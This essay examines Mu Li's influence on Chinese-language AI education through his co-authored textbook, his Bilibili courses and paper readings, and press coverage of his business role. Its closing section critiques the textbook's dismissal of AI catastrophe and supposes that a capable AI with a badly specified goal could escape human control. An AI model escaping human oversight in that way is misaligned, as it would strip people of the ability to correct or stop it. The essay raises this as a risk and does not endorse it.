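# Mu Li's influence on Chinese-language AI education and public understanding of AI

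## Mu Li and the Chinese edition of Dive into Deep Learning

Mu Li (李沐) is a machine-learning researcher, textbook author and company founder with a large Chinese-speaking audience. He and three co-authors wrote *Dive into Deep Learning* (动手学深度学习), a free textbook with code that readers can run. He also lectures on the Chinese video site Bilibili. Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks on examples, is the basis of today's chatbots and image generators.

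Li earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Alexander Smola and Dave Andersen, with a thesis on spreading machine-learning work across many computers. On his university page, he lists two periods at the Chinese search company Baidu and the paper that introduced MXNet, the open-source deep-learning library he co-founded. He is the second of the paper's ten authors, after Tianqi Chen. At Amazon he rose to senior principal scientist. Boson AI, a California start-up, names Smola and Li as its founders in a job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Modeling*. Another co-founder, Zheng, says he started there in March 2023. Herrera (2026) reports in *How an ex-AWS scientist plans to take on OpenAI and Meta* that Boson had raised $70 million by July 2026 and was about to release a speech-to-speech model. Herrera calls Smola the founder and does not mention Li.

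### Reach and influence

Reach is how many people or institutions use or watch something, as measured by views, followers, course adoptions or copies. Influence is a change in what people learn, believe or do that would not have happened without the source. A student who learns from Li's book in a course that would otherwise have used a similar one adds to the book's reach but hardly to its influence.

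For now, the public record on the book consists mostly of counts and endorsements. Counts can establish its reach if we know who did the counting, but showing influence requires a comparison. Somebody might test students before and after a department switched to the book, or find lecturers who rebuilt a course around it and can say what they taught before. Terminology could provide smaller pieces of evidence. *动手学深度学习* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2023) translates "dropout", a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, as 暂退法. If that term replaced the English word in later Chinese papers, a researcher could date the change and trace it back.

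### From a code repository to two printed books

The Chinese text came first, in a repository (a public folder of text and code) created on GitHub on 23 August 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The English repository followed in October 2018, according to Star History's *d2l-ai/d2l-en*. In spring 2019 a deep-learning course at the University of California, Berkeley used the book, and the authors put Chinese versions of the slides online. That September the Chinese repository topped GitHub's daily list of trending Python projects. Star History's *d2l-ai/d2l-zh* records it on GitHub's trending lists on 103 days up to October 2024, 60 of them in 2019 or 2021, the year of Li's video course.

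Amazon, which then employed Li and Smola, had its own reasons to back the book. Amazon Science, its research news site, presented the book as a remedy for a shortage of people with machine-learning skills. The early code also ran on MXNet, which the authors describe as Amazon's preferred library. Anirudh Dagar later adapted MXNet code to PyTorch, a rival library that began at Facebook, and Yuan Tang (唐源) adapted it to Google's TensorFlow. According to Amazon Science, the authors hoped these additions would bring the book a wider audience. A team at Baidu later based a version for Baidu's own library, PaddlePaddle, on the newer PyTorch code.

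Dive into Deep Learning was originally built on MXNet but adopted the libraries its readers wanted. Its reach is easy to document, yet it did not draw a generation of students to MXNet, as a popular textbook might have done. This is only slight evidence against the book's influence, since textbooks play a minor part in the choice of software.

The second Chinese edition reached release 2.0.0 on 18 August 2023. A reader's bibliography lists a printed Chinese edition from Posts & Telecom Press (人民邮电出版社) in the same year. Cambridge University Press published the English paperback in December 2023, on 7 December according to the Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong. The Cambridge edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2023) has eleven chapters over 574 pages and ends with attention and transformers, the network design behind current language models. The Chinese release has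 fifteen chapters and continues with optimisation, computing performance, computer vision and natural language processing.

The book began in Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues explain in the repository's Chinese README that they will write new editions in English first. They want help from the larger English-speaking community, and will then bring the changes back into Chinese.

Individual contributions to the book are hard to establish. Aston Zhang was a scientist at Amazon, Zachary Lipton an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon with an Amazon post, and Smola an Amazon vice president. Neither these positions nor the order of names shows who wrote which chapter, and Li is listed third in the online Chinese release but second in that reader's entry for the printed one. The preface thanks hundreds of contributors for corrections and improvements, along with the Amazon executives who supplied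 time and resources. Any figure for the book's reach therefore reflects a team's work, for which Li deserves only part of the credit.

### One lesson, built twice

Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with two standard textbooks. They write that Christopher Bishop's book covers each topic so thoroughly that a beginner must do a lot of work before reaching linear regression. The book by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues surveys the concepts without tying them to code. Zhang and colleagues instead aim to introduce an idea when the reader needs it, and sometimes to use a tool before explaining why it works. They admit that this requires some trust from the reader.

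Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, is the first full example. The book's introduction prepares it with a blocked drain. A contractor charges one customer $350 for three hours and another $250 for two. Most people can see the rule: $50 for turning up and $100 an hour. As a model it reads

price = w × hours + b, with w = 100 and b = 50.

A program has to find the parameters w and b by repeated correction. In section 3.2 the reader writes the whole procedure by hand, using only array arithmetic and automatic differentiation (software that computes slopes). The reader generates a dataset, feeds it to the program in small batches, gives the parameters starting values and defines the model. The reader then writes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are, the rule that adjusts the parameters, and the training loop.

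On the two drain bills, the loop starts with w and b at zero, so both predictions are $0. The loss, which is half the squared error averaged over the bills, is 46,250. Its slope is −775 with respect to w and −300 with respect to b, so both parameters should rise. With a learning rate (the size of the step) of 0.1, w becomes 77.5 and b becomes 30. The model now predicts $262.50 and $185, and the loss has dropped to about 2,970. Many more such steps bring w close to 100 and b close to 50.

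In section 3.3 the reader repeats the exercise with the library's ready-made parts for the model, the loss and the adjustment rule. The two sections have the same seven sub-headings, with one pair in a different order, so a student can compare them to see which handwritten lines each library call replaces. Dive into Deep Learning also gives both versions for classification, multilayer networks and recurrent networks, which process sequences.

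All of this is in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with code that readers can edit and rerun. If a reader raises the learning rate in the drain example from 0.1 to 0.3, the first step overshoots and the loss climbs to about 71,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that some intuitions come only from this kind of tinkering, because there is no theory yet of exactly how to adjust the code.

It is a plausible way to teach, but there is little evidence that it works better than the alternatives, and most of that evidence comes from endorsements that the authors chose to print. The most useful endorsement is from Colin Raffel, then at the University of North Carolina. Zhang and colleagues quote him as having used the book in his own course, though he doesn't compare it with anything else.

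### Who counted the universities

Deep Java Library's *Dive into Deep Learning*, a Java adaptation that cites the 2020 text, still gives an early adoption figure of 175 universities in 40 countries. By about 2024, co-author Zhang's personal page listed 500 universities in 70 countries. The Chinese repository gave the same figure in November 2026, as "more than" 500 and 70.

These are the authors' own totals, and they combine the Chinese and English editions, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the 500 are in China or how many use the Chinese text. The README heading for the list is "textbook or reference book" (教材或参考书), which covers both lecturers who build a term's teaching on the book and those who only include it on a reading list.

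The older list, on Deep Java Library's page, names 78 of the 175 universities. Eleven are in mainland China, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Zhejiang. The list gives no course, teacher or year for any of them. The same page offers a printed copy to people who use the book to teach "(or plan to)". The count may draw on replies to that offer, in which case some entries reflect only plans to teach with the book.

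Chinese syllabuses that assign particular chapters, with enrolment numbers, would be far better evidence, as would sales figures from Posts & Telecom Press. The book's own adoption pages provide neither. The closest thing to a sales figure is the English paperback's ranking of third among Tenlong's English-language books in November 2024, which gives some indication of readership in Taiwan but doesn't measure use in mainland classrooms.

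GitHub's counts are more current than the university total, and the book's authors don't compile them. On 21 November 2026, Star History listed the Chinese repository with 82,600 stars and 12,500 forks. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, while a fork is a user's own copy of the project, which is a step closer to working with it. The English repository had 28,600 stars and 5,000 forks that April, so the Chinese edition has nearly three times as many stars.

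The trend is harder to interpret than the total. In May 2025 Ecosyste.ms recorded 69,159 stars and 11,614 forks, or about one fork for every six stars. Over the next eighteen months the repository gained about 13,400 stars but only about 900 forks, or one for every fifteen stars. Newer users seem more inclined to bookmark the book than to copy it, but this is a hint at most, because readers can also download the notebooks from the book's website. The book's forum shows a similar gap between views and replies. For instance, the Chinese thread on numerical stability has more than 8,000 views and a dozen replies. Readers were still posting in other Chinese threads in 2025 and 2026.

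### Where the book shows its age

Readers have repeatedly had trouble with the book's own code package. To avoid repetition, Zhang and colleagues collect functions from earlier lessons in a package called d2l, which later lessons call. A comment, #@save, marks each block of code that goes into it. On the forum, readers have asked how to use #@save, why d2l will not install in their environment, and whether they can change a function after saving it. In the preface, Zhang and colleagues defend the package as lightweight and say that an appendix documents its contents. That seems fair for a student who works straight through the book. It is less convincing for someone who copies a section and starts modifying it, as they recommend, because anyone who copies a late lesson must also include the package or rewrite the missing pieces.

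The software has also aged. The installation instructions for the MXNet version of the August 2023 release use Python 3.9 and MXNet 1.7.0. The authors warn there that printed code may fail under later versions of MXNet and say they plan to keep the online text up to date. However, when Ecosyste.ms checked the Chinese repository in May 2025, its last change dated from 30 July 2024. Good First Issue's *d2l-ai/d2l-en*, updated in December 2025, lists the English repository's latest change as 18 August 2024. In the week to 21 November 2026, the Chinese repository gained 129 stars but no new code or text.

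How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the book. *Dive into Deep Learning zh*, an unsigned software-directory entry on legost.in and a weak source, recommends the book as a foundation and refers readers to current papers and documentation for new architectures and production models. Gradient descent has not changed since 2023, so a lesson on it remains useful even if the installation instructions stop working.

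The Chinese edition's two chapters on language start with word vectors and end with BERT, a model Google released in 2018, and ways of fine-tuning it, or training it further for a particular task. The authors revised the book as the field moved. Amazon Science's *Dive into Deep Learning adds attention mechanism chapter* describes one addition, and the English text later gained a section on large-scale pretraining with transformers. But the Chinese edition has no chapter on how companies turn a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions, and under the authors' English-first plan, any such chapter would appear in English before Chinese.

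## The video courses and paper readings

Video has let Li keep up with the field better than the book has. The Chinese edition's language chapters stop at BERT, but a reading of OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared on his Bilibili channel on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after the model came out. The channel, 跟李沐学AI ("Learn AI with Li Mu"), mainly offers a beginners' course from 2021 and a series of paper readings (论文精读), which go through one research paper at a time, usually paragraph by paragraph.

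### The 2021 course

Li taught the course online from March to August 2021, and the recordings are free to watch. The book's project site, D2L, lists him as the sole teacher. He had taught the Berkeley course with Smola two years earlier. Students needed only basic Python and some mathematics. They studied multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers), convolutional networks (which pick out local patterns, as in images), recurrent networks, and attention mechanisms (which weigh the parts of an input against one another). They then applied them to typical tasks in computer vision and language.

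The Berkeley description stresses efficiency and running models across several machines. For the Chinese course, Li promised instead to show how to write every detail in PyTorch. Although he was still at Amazon and had co-founded MXNet, he chose a rival library, which fits the book's move towards the libraries readers were using. He also announced four competitions in which students would apply what they had learned to practical problems.

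Lu's notes on the second lesson, *跟李沐学AI 02 深度学习介绍【动手学深度学习v2】*, show that it starts with examples of what deep learning can do, from detecting objects to generating text. It then turns to a business problem, choosing which advertisements to show beside search results. The model takes in the advertiser, the product description and the product picture, and predicts how often users will click. The search company ranks the advertisements by that click rate multiplied by the advertiser's bid. An advertiser who bids 10 yuan and has a predicted click rate of 2% scores 0.20. A rival who bids only 4 yuan but has a predicted rate of 6% scores 0.24 and ranks higher.

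The company then trains its next model on what it displayed and what users clicked. According to Lu's notes, the current model controls the displays, so it also affects the data used to train the next one. Beginners therefore meet deep learning as one part of a running business in their second lesson, before any of the mathematics. They see separate jobs for the person who knows the advertising trade, the data scientist who builds the model and the AI specialist who improves it.

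### Fifty-nine videos and a long gap

The paper readings began on 6 October 2021, while Li was also teaching a practical machine-learning course at Stanford with Smola and Qingqing Huang. Li's catalogue of the series, in a copy from about March 2025, lists 59 videos totalling about 52 and a half hours. Fourteen date from the last three months of 2021 and 35 from 2022. Five more appeared by the end of March 2023, then the series stopped for sixteen months. It resumed on 31 July 2024 with a five-part reading of Meta's Llama 3.1, which ended on 4 September.

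The gap began in the month when Zheng, Li's co-founder, says he started at Boson AI. The new company could explain the gap, but the timing is the only evidence.

There are a few signs of activity since. SourcePulse's *paper-reading*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, mentions a reading on OpenAI's video generator Sora that is missing from the 2025 copy of the catalogue. The entry looks machine-written, so it is weak evidence of a later video. On 10 September, NetEase (2026) announced in *快去提问！沐神空降小红书，在线答疑* that Li was answering questions on the social network Xiaohongshu. The headline uses his usual nickname among Chinese programmers, 沐神 (roughly "Mu the god"), and does not mention a new lecture.

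Li says he chooses influential deep-learning papers from the past ten years, which he calls must-reads, or recent ones he finds interesting. He also invites viewers to make requests. He says he leans towards work that the 2021 course left out, but the transformer has both a lesson in the course and a paper reading. He spent 98 minutes on his own 2014 paper about the parameter server, a system for training very large models across many machines. Only the reading of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, is longer, by less than a minute.

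The catalogue's summary line lists 67 papers, 32 of them recorded, but it is out of date. The list below it has at least 90 papers, about 60 of them ticked. Many of the ticked papers were covered together in survey videos rather than read closely. For instance, two videos lasting just under three hours cover thirteen papers on contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Coverage of other areas is thin, with nine of the ten papers on object detection and eleven of the thirteen on generative models still unticked.

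Nine of the 59 videos cover how to do research rather than particular papers. Four of these work through *The Craft of Research* (研究的艺术), a handbook from the University of Chicago Press, and others deal with finding an idea or judging the value of one's own work. Introductions to neural networks are widely available, but advice on doing research usually comes from a supervisor, so these videos may matter more to students with a poor supervisor or none.

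### Reading a paper in three passes

The first video in the series, *How to Read a Paper* (如何读论文), lasts less than seven minutes. In it Li recommends up to three passes:

1. Read the title, the abstract and the conclusion, glance at the main figures and tables, and decide whether the paper is worth more time.
2. Go through the whole paper without stopping at proofs or fine detail. Work out what each figure shows and what each part is for, and mark any cited papers that look necessary.
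3. Follow the paper closely, paragraph by paragraph, and keep asking how you would have tackled the same problem or run the same experiment.

Most papers should not get a third pass. The method is meant to let readers stop early without feeling they have wasted their time.

*How to Read a Paper* (Keshav, 2016) had already proposed three passes, arguing that researchers spend hundreds of hours a year reading papers but are rarely taught how. Li added a long series of demonstrations in Chinese. The earliest ones resemble the passes. On 14 October 2021 the channel posted a 20-minute look back at AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom, and the next day it posted a 55-minute reading of the AlexNet paper, paragraph by paragraph. The two videos on ResNet, a later image classifier, ran 12 minutes and then 54.

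The transformer reading followed on 27 October as a single 87-minute video. The conference paper has eleven pages, including references, so the video averages about eight minutes a page. One viewer's notes follow the paper's headings in order, from the abstract to the conclusion, and mention a digression in which Li explained the difference between batch and layer normalisation. The paper uses layer normalisation but barely explains it, so a newcomer would probably get stuck there.

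Both techniques rescale the numbers inside a network to an average of zero and a standard spread, but they group different numbers together. Suppose a network holds the numbers 1 and 3 for one sentence and 5 and 11 for another.

| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 3 | 5, 11 |
| After batch normalisation | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| After layer normalisation | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

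If one sentence is represented by the numbers 1 and 3 and another by 5 and 11, batch normalisation groups numbers across the sentences, 1 with 5 and 3 with 11. Layer normalisation groups the numbers within each sentence, so it doesn't depend on other sentences, which is convenient when sentences differ in length.

The catalogue also lists three works mentioned in the video: a Stanford survey of more than 200 pages, a study of layer normalisation, and a study of what attention contributes to the transformer. All three appeared at least two years after the transformer paper, so viewers heard about some later research that a translation of the paper could not have included.

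On the method's third pass, readers are supposed to do the thinking themselves, but someone who watches Li do it for an hour and a half can easily skip that part. A beginner may still need to see it done a few times first. The videos probably help most after viewers have tried reading the paper alone, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Who presents the videos

The catalogue lists each video's date, length and links, but not its presenter. Li did not make the series alone. Yi Zhu (朱毅), who worked with him and Smola at Amazon and then joined Boson AI, writes in *About me* that he enjoys recording technical videos, and he directs readers to the paper-reading series on Bilibili and YouTube. He does not list his own episodes.

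Zhu's research interests give some indication of which videos he presented. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on video understanding and released a survey of video action recognition in December 2020. The channel's two-part lecture on video understanding links to that survey. His other interests include self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on data without human labels, and models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. Fourteen of the 59 videos, lasting about 16 hours in total, fall into these three fields. If Zhu presented all of them, he presented nearly a third of the series by running time. This is only a rough guess, since Li may have presented some of the fourteen and Zhu may have presented videos on other subjects.

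Viewers do not always distinguish between the presenters. *CLIP Paper Walkthrough*, a viewer's notes on the February 2022 reading, credits Li's channel but names no presenter, even though CLIP is in Zhu's field. The notes are thorough, covering the training procedure, eight limitations of the model and sample code for running it, so the omission is unlikely to be careless. Because the channel carries Li's name, a colleague's good lecture adds to Li's reputation, and the channel's audience, like the book's, belongs to a group rather than to Li alone.

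### What the audience figures can and cannot show

The catalogue displays live view counts for individual videos from Bilibili, YouTube and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. These show current totals but provide no dated record of growth. Adding the three together would also double-count anyone who used two of the sites.

GitHub stars give a firmer number, though only for the catalogue, not the videos. An undated SourcePulse entry lists the catalogue's repository with 33,426 stars, about two-fifths as many as the Chinese edition of the book had in November 2026. The catalogue had gained 275 stars in the previous thirty days, about nine a day, although it had last been changed about a year earlier. The book's repository was gaining stars about twice as fast in November. People were evidently still finding and bookmarking the old readings, even if few new ones were appearing.

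Another Bilibili teacher, 张子豪 (Zhang Zihao, who posts as 同济子豪兄), also reads classic AI papers, sentence by sentence, and reproduces their code, which Li's series mostly leaves to the viewer. He teaches Chinese versions of two Stanford courses, on computer vision and on networks for graph data. By his own account, in a profile from around 2023, he had 200,000 followers and three appearances on the site's list of popular videos.

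The existence of Li's channel matters more here than its size. A student who had never heard of him could still have found free, detailed paper readings in Chinese, so some of his video views add to his reach but hardly to his influence. But nobody else could have given the parameter-server reading in the same way, because Li was the paper's first author and could explain his own decisions. Someone else could much more easily have given the reading of a standard paper such as ResNet.

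Even a complete set of view counts would not show how many people watched. The Llama 3.1 reading, for example, has five parts, so 1,000 total views could mean 1,000 people who each watched one part or 200 who watched all five. The five parts together last 104 minutes, only six minutes longer than the single CLIP video, so splitting a lecture can multiply a channel's views without adding any viewers. A view also does not show that anyone reached the end. Bilibili's records of where people stop watching would be far more informative.

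Learning is even harder to measure. The four competitions in the 2021 course could help, because a scored entry shows that a student built something and how well it worked. Lecture notes are weaker evidence, but they show what a viewer took away. The person who took notes on the transformer reading copied out the model's structure in detail and recorded the training settings, but admitted to not really understanding the paper's comparison of computing requirements.

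## How his summaries and industry judgments spread

Li's catalogue of paper readings describes most papers in a few words, which viewers can check before watching an hour-long video. It describes MAE, a 2021 method that trains an image model by hiding parts of pictures, as BERT的CV版, "the computer-vision version of BERT". It describes ViT, which applied the transformer to images in 2020, as Transformer杀入CV界, roughly "the transformer storms computer vision". The MAE reading lasts 47 minutes and the ViT reading lasts 71.

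These labels frame a paper by telling an audience what it amounts to and why it matters. An explanation shows how the method works, in enough detail for the audience to reason about it. Someone who has followed an explanation of MAE can guess what would happen if it hid a tenth of each picture, but knowing only that MAE resembles BERT is not enough to make that guess. A catalogue needs short labels, and even people who never watched the video can repeat them.

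### The story in the labels

Some of the labels almost explain the method. The catalogue describes VGG, an image network from 2014, as a deeper network built from 3×3 convolutions. For SimCLR, a contrastive-learning method, it lists altered copies of each image, a small extra network, and long training on large batches.

Other labels describe a paper's place in history, and one of these is too generous. The catalogue lists GAN, a 2014 paper, as the pioneering work of generative models (生成模型的开创工作). GAN pioneered training two networks against each other, but researchers had been building generative models since at least the 1980s.

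The catalogue's labels occasionally include a judgment. The label for the 2021 paper *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* is 号称超越 GAN ("claims to surpass GANs"), which adds a note of doubt that is not in the title.

The catalogue also divides much of computer vision into a list of convolutional networks and a list of transformers, with MAE in the second. A student who reads down the page sees a design from language research taking over the study of images. That is a fair account of 2020 and 2021, but MAE would have fitted just as well in the catalogue's separate list of methods that learn without human labels, where the comment on MoCo is that unsupervised training works well too. The catalogue is on Li's GitHub account and its introduction is in the first person, though his collaborators may have written some of the comments.

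### Testing the MAE label

BERT learns by filling gaps in text. Its training program picks about 15% of the word pieces, replaces most of them with a placeholder, and has the network predict the originals. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, Kaiming He and colleagues do much the same with square patches of a picture. Li's description is therefore right about the central idea and its purpose, which is to learn from unlabelled data.

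Kaiming He and colleagues themselves discuss BERT in the MAE paper, and ask why its approach had been slower to succeed with images. Part of their answer is that words are dense with meaning, while neighbouring patches of a photograph often look alike. If only a few patches are missing, a network can fill them in by continuing the nearby lines and colours, without learning anything about the objects, so MAE hides 75% of the patches.

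Hiding so much of the image also makes it useful to change the network. BERT runs the whole text, including placeholders, through one network. MAE uses a large encoder that receives only the visible patches, then a much smaller decoder that fills in the pixels using the encoder's output and placeholders for the missing patches. Engineers discard the decoder after training.

Cutting a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The table compares MAE on that image with BERT on a text of 196 word pieces.

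| | BERT | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces to predict | about 29 | 147 |
| Pieces entering the main network | 196 | 49 |
| Comparisons in one attention step | 38,416 | 2,401 |
| What the network predicts | words | pixel values |

Attention compares every piece with every other, so processing a quarter of the pieces requires a sixteenth of the comparisons. Total computation falls by less, because the work in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the number of pieces and the decoder still handles all 196. Kaiming He and colleagues report that training runs at least three times faster.

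The MAE paper's abstract names two core designs, the asymmetric pair of networks and the high share of hidden patches. Li's label mentions neither, so it covers only what MAE shares with earlier work. The label fits BEiT somewhat better. That Microsoft method came out five months before MAE, and its full title includes "BERT Pre-Training of Image Transformers". BEiT hides about 40% of the patches and puts placeholders through its main network.

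The ViT label leaves out how much training data the model needed. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues fed image patches to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. When they trained it only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled pictures, it did slightly worse than ResNets of similar size. It overtook them after training on collections of 14 million to 300 million pictures. A student who took the label as advice and trained a ViT from scratch on a few thousand photographs would probably have done better with a convolutional network. Pretrained versions, which anyone can now download, have made that mistake less likely.

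### Notes, reposts and the problem of credit

The catalogue links to Zhihu copies of 20 of the 59 videos, the latest from 10 March 2022. Viewers then pass the material on, most visibly in their notes. The notes on the advertising lesson and on CLIP, for example, both credit Li's channel.

Some of this note-taking is organised. MLNLP, a Chinese machine learning and language processing community, says it especially wants to help beginners. Its popular GitHub repositories include DeepLearning-MuLi-Notes, described as "Notes about courses Dive into Deep Learning by Mu Li". The same page has notes on an MIT linear algebra course, a tool for finding papers, and advice on avoiding small errors in submissions, so a beginner looking for help with a first paper can easily find Li's course there. The description names only Li, although the book Dive into Deep Learning has four authors.

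Thorough notes, such as those on CLIP, include much more than slogans. But people who write up an hour-long lecture are likely to be among its most attentive viewers, so their notes are weak evidence of what someone understands after only hearing in a group chat that MAE is BERT for pictures.

That phrase is very hard to trace. A blogger on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, might have taken it from Li, from the MAE paper's discussion of BERT or from the title of BEiT, or might have come up with it independently. A post is evidence of Li's influence only if it credits him, and even then he may only have supplied a convenient phrase for something the blogger already knew. The same is true of recap videos. Study groups are even harder to trace because their conversations after a video usually leave no public record.

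The verb in the ViT label, 杀入 ("to storm" or "fight one's way into"), looks more distinctive but is common in headlines. 新智元 (2026), an AI news outlet also known as Xinzhiyuan, used it in a headline about Li himself, *大神李沐杀入世界模型* ("The great Li Mu storms into world models"). A writer could therefore choose the verb without having read the catalogue.

Dates would help more. The MAE paper appeared on 11 November 2021 and Li's video reading of it on 8 December, so bloggers who made the BERT comparison in between could not have learned it from the video. If many of them did, Li repeated a description that was already in circulation. If the comparison was rare until December and then spread, often with a credit to him, he probably helped to spread it. An uncredited post that repeated one of his mistakes would also be better evidence than one that repeated something correct, because two people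 are less likely to make the same mistake independently.

### Li's judgments in 2024

In 2024 Li gave a talk at Shanghai Jiao Tong University about compute, data, algorithms, models that combine text with sound or images, and the choice between general and specialised models. He also published an essay about a year of running a company. Judging the forecasts in either would require a transcript, because their dates and qualifications matter so much. The points below come from a second-hand summary of his views as a founder, which conveys his outlook but not his exact words.

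According to that summary, Li thinks data determines the best a model can be and algorithms determine the worst. He praises Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for investing heavily in data. He regards language models as machine learning on a larger scale and thinks they are still far from general intelligence because they learn by cramming. He advises people to take them seriously without mythologising them. He also resents the price of Nvidia's chips, which he says can account for half of a start-up's costs.

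"Far from general intelligence" has no date or definition attached, so it can't be scored as right or wrong, however much AI has improved since. The remark about chips is easier to check, because company accounts would show whether it was true, but it is a description of the market at the time, not a prediction.

### One announcement in several outlets

In November 2026, press coverage spread one of Li's judgments much further than lecture notes could. On the morning of 15 November, the AI news outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin, 2026) reported in *刚刚，李沐加入Aimotion！出任联创兼CTO* that he had become co-founder and chief technology officer of Aimotion, a Silicon Valley company. He kept the same two titles at Boson AI. 新智元 published its article the next morning. 量子位 (QbitAI, 2026) followed with *李沐加盟的Aimotion，是一家什么AI公司？*, which the portal Sina carried on the evening of 17 November.

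Aimotion sells AI for sales and marketing to car companies and other businesses whose customers take a long time to decide. It had just raised tens of millions of dollars in a round led by BAI Capital. 新智元 gives the fullest account of Aimotion's products, a range called Octo that finds potential buyers, keeps in touch with them over long periods and analyses data from several platforms.

Aimotion and Boson now plan to build what they call an industrial-grade world model (产业级世界模型). A world model predicts how a situation will develop and what an action will lead to. The usual examples concern physical things, such as traffic around a self-driving car, but Aimotion's would represent business rules, how customers decide, and cause and effect in a sale. 新智元 illustrates this with a customer who keeps asking about finance. Where a simple chatbot would answer each question as it comes, the planned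 system would work out what is worrying the customer and choose between suggesting a test drive and calculating the old car's trade-in value. Neither company has published a working version or any results, and Aimotion says only that it will release details later.

All three outlets quote Li's view that AI's next stage lies in complex commercial uses, where it can bring out the value of the next generation of business agents. The Chinese sentence is identical in all three except for a comma, and they describe what the world model will represent in nearly identical words. They most likely drew on a shared company text. 新智元 attributes the news to an Aimotion announcement, and 量子位 notes at the end that it published the piece with permission and that the views are the original author's. The three reports therefore amount to one statement by Li and are not evidence that three newsrooms examined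 it.

Smaller outlets also covered the appointment. ITBear (2026) ran two items, one titled *李沐新增Aimotion联创兼CTO身份，携Boson AI双线布局产业级世界模型*. DoNews ran a short item, *李沐加入Aimotion 出任联创兼CTO*, which described his new post and his career but left out the forecast.

The longer articles add to the announcement. 机器之心 calls Li "Mu the god" whom everyone likes, describes *Dive into Deep Learning* as countless people's first textbook, and ends by saying he has already bet on AI learning to do business. 新智元 gives useful background on why selling cars is difficult for a chatbot, and reminds readers of his book and his Bilibili readings. The appointment is news because of his teaching, which also links a company's sales argument to someone readers already know. None of the three articles quotes a customer, a competitor or an independent researcher, or gives a figure for how well Aimotion's existing products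 work.

### Commercial interest and practical knowledge

Li's statement about the next stage of AI describes Aimotion's market almost exactly, so his company benefits if customers and investors believe it. He may well be sincere, since people tend to start companies around ideas they believe in. But a new chief technology officer was unlikely to say that commercial agents were overrated, so Li would probably have said much the same thing whatever the evidence. Herrera reports that Boson is trying to compete with OpenAI and Meta in voice models, so anything Li says about the future of speech calls for similar caution.

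Li is also worth listening to because he has built software for training large models, worked at a cloud company and run a start-up, so he knows about costs and failures that seldom appear in papers. His interest in commercial uses also predates the Aimotion announcement. In his 2021 course, five years before he joined the marketing firm, he taught beginners how a search company ranks advertisements, though he was working for Amazon then and so was not a disinterested observer.

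Some of his judgments also run against his own interests. A founder who sells AI models gains little by praising Anthropic's data or by telling people not to mythologise language models, so those remarks deserve more weight. His complaint about Nvidia's prices is partly self-interested, because he would benefit from cheaper chips. He knows from experience what a start-up spends on them, which makes him a better source on that than most commentators, but he is not a neutral judge of whether the price is fair.

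Students who trust Li because of his teaching can usually check what he taught them by running the notebook, changing the learning rate and watching the loss. They cannot check a claim about selling cars this way, and his skill at explaining a transformer does not show whether a buyer will trust an AI agent. Aimotion could test such claims by randomly assigning enquiries to its system or to a dealer's usual staff, then publishing the number of sales, returns and complaints, and how often a person had to step in.

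## What he teaches about safety and risk, and what he leaves out

Running a notebook does not help students judge which dangers of AI matter. Li covers bias, gives some attention to harmful output and misuse, and almost ignores loss of human control over AI systems.

### The textbook on superintelligence

*Dive into Deep Learning* discusses an AI catastrophe in half a page, at the end of the introduction's list of deep learning successes. Zhang and colleagues write that non-technical articles often bring up the "singularity" (奇点), when machine-learning systems would become sentient and make decisions about human livelihoods independently of their masters. They respond that, fortunately, a sentient AI that could control its creators is still far off (还很远).

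They give two reasons. Engineers design, train and deploy each AI system for a specific goal, so any appearance of general intelligence is an illusion produced by rules, heuristics and statistical models. And nobody has built an artificial general intelligence that can reason about itself and improve its own design while solving general tasks. As far as they knew, everyday uses of AI were a more pressing worry than a malicious superintelligence destroying humanity. Automation may take the jobs of lorry drivers and shop assistants, and careless use of statistical models may produce bias by race, sex or age.

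The passage probably predates modern chatbots, since a table in the same chapter ends at 2020 and the examples of success include Go, poker and voice assistants. But it remained in the August 2023 release, almost nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Both reasons are weaker now, because a single model handles many kinds of work and AI writes much of the code at the companies that build it.

The passage also presents a weak version of the worry. To escape human control, an AI system might need only to be capable and to pursue a goal that its developers specified badly. It would not need to be sentient or malicious.

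Twelve pages earlier, the book teaches a rule that makes the ranking of dangers less obvious. In its example, a classifier gives a mushroom a 20% chance of being a deadly death cap. The book says nobody should eat it, because a sensible decision depends on the chance of each outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. By that rule, a remote catastrophe could outrank a common harm if it were bad enough. The rule can't settle the ranking alone, because the book treats death as an infinite loss, which makes any risk of death decisive, however small. A reader would need estimates of both chance and loss, and the introduction offers neither.

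The passage shows what a beginner reads in Li's book, but he is one of four authors, so it is weak evidence of his own views on AI risk in 2026.

### Fairness in prose, data shift in code

Zhang and colleagues treat bias more carefully. In Section 4.9.5, on fairness, responsibility and transparency in machine learning, they write that an engineer who deploys a model is usually supplying a tool for making decisions about people. They argue that accuracy is then seldom the right measure. A hospital needs to know which groups of patients a diagnostic system fails. If one kind of mistake in labelling a photograph would be racist and another harmless, the engineer may have to set different thresholds for them.

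Their main example is predictive policing. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime and each officer records one offence a week. If the police send 60 officers to the first district and 40 to the second, they will record 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. A model trained on those records will predict 50% more crime in the first district. If the police then move ten officers from the second district to the first, they will record 70 and 30 offences the next week, which will seem to confirm the prediction. The book's term for this is 失控反馈循环, a "runaway feedback loop". The Chinese word for "runaway" also means "out of control", but the passage is about data, not about an AI system that resists its operators.

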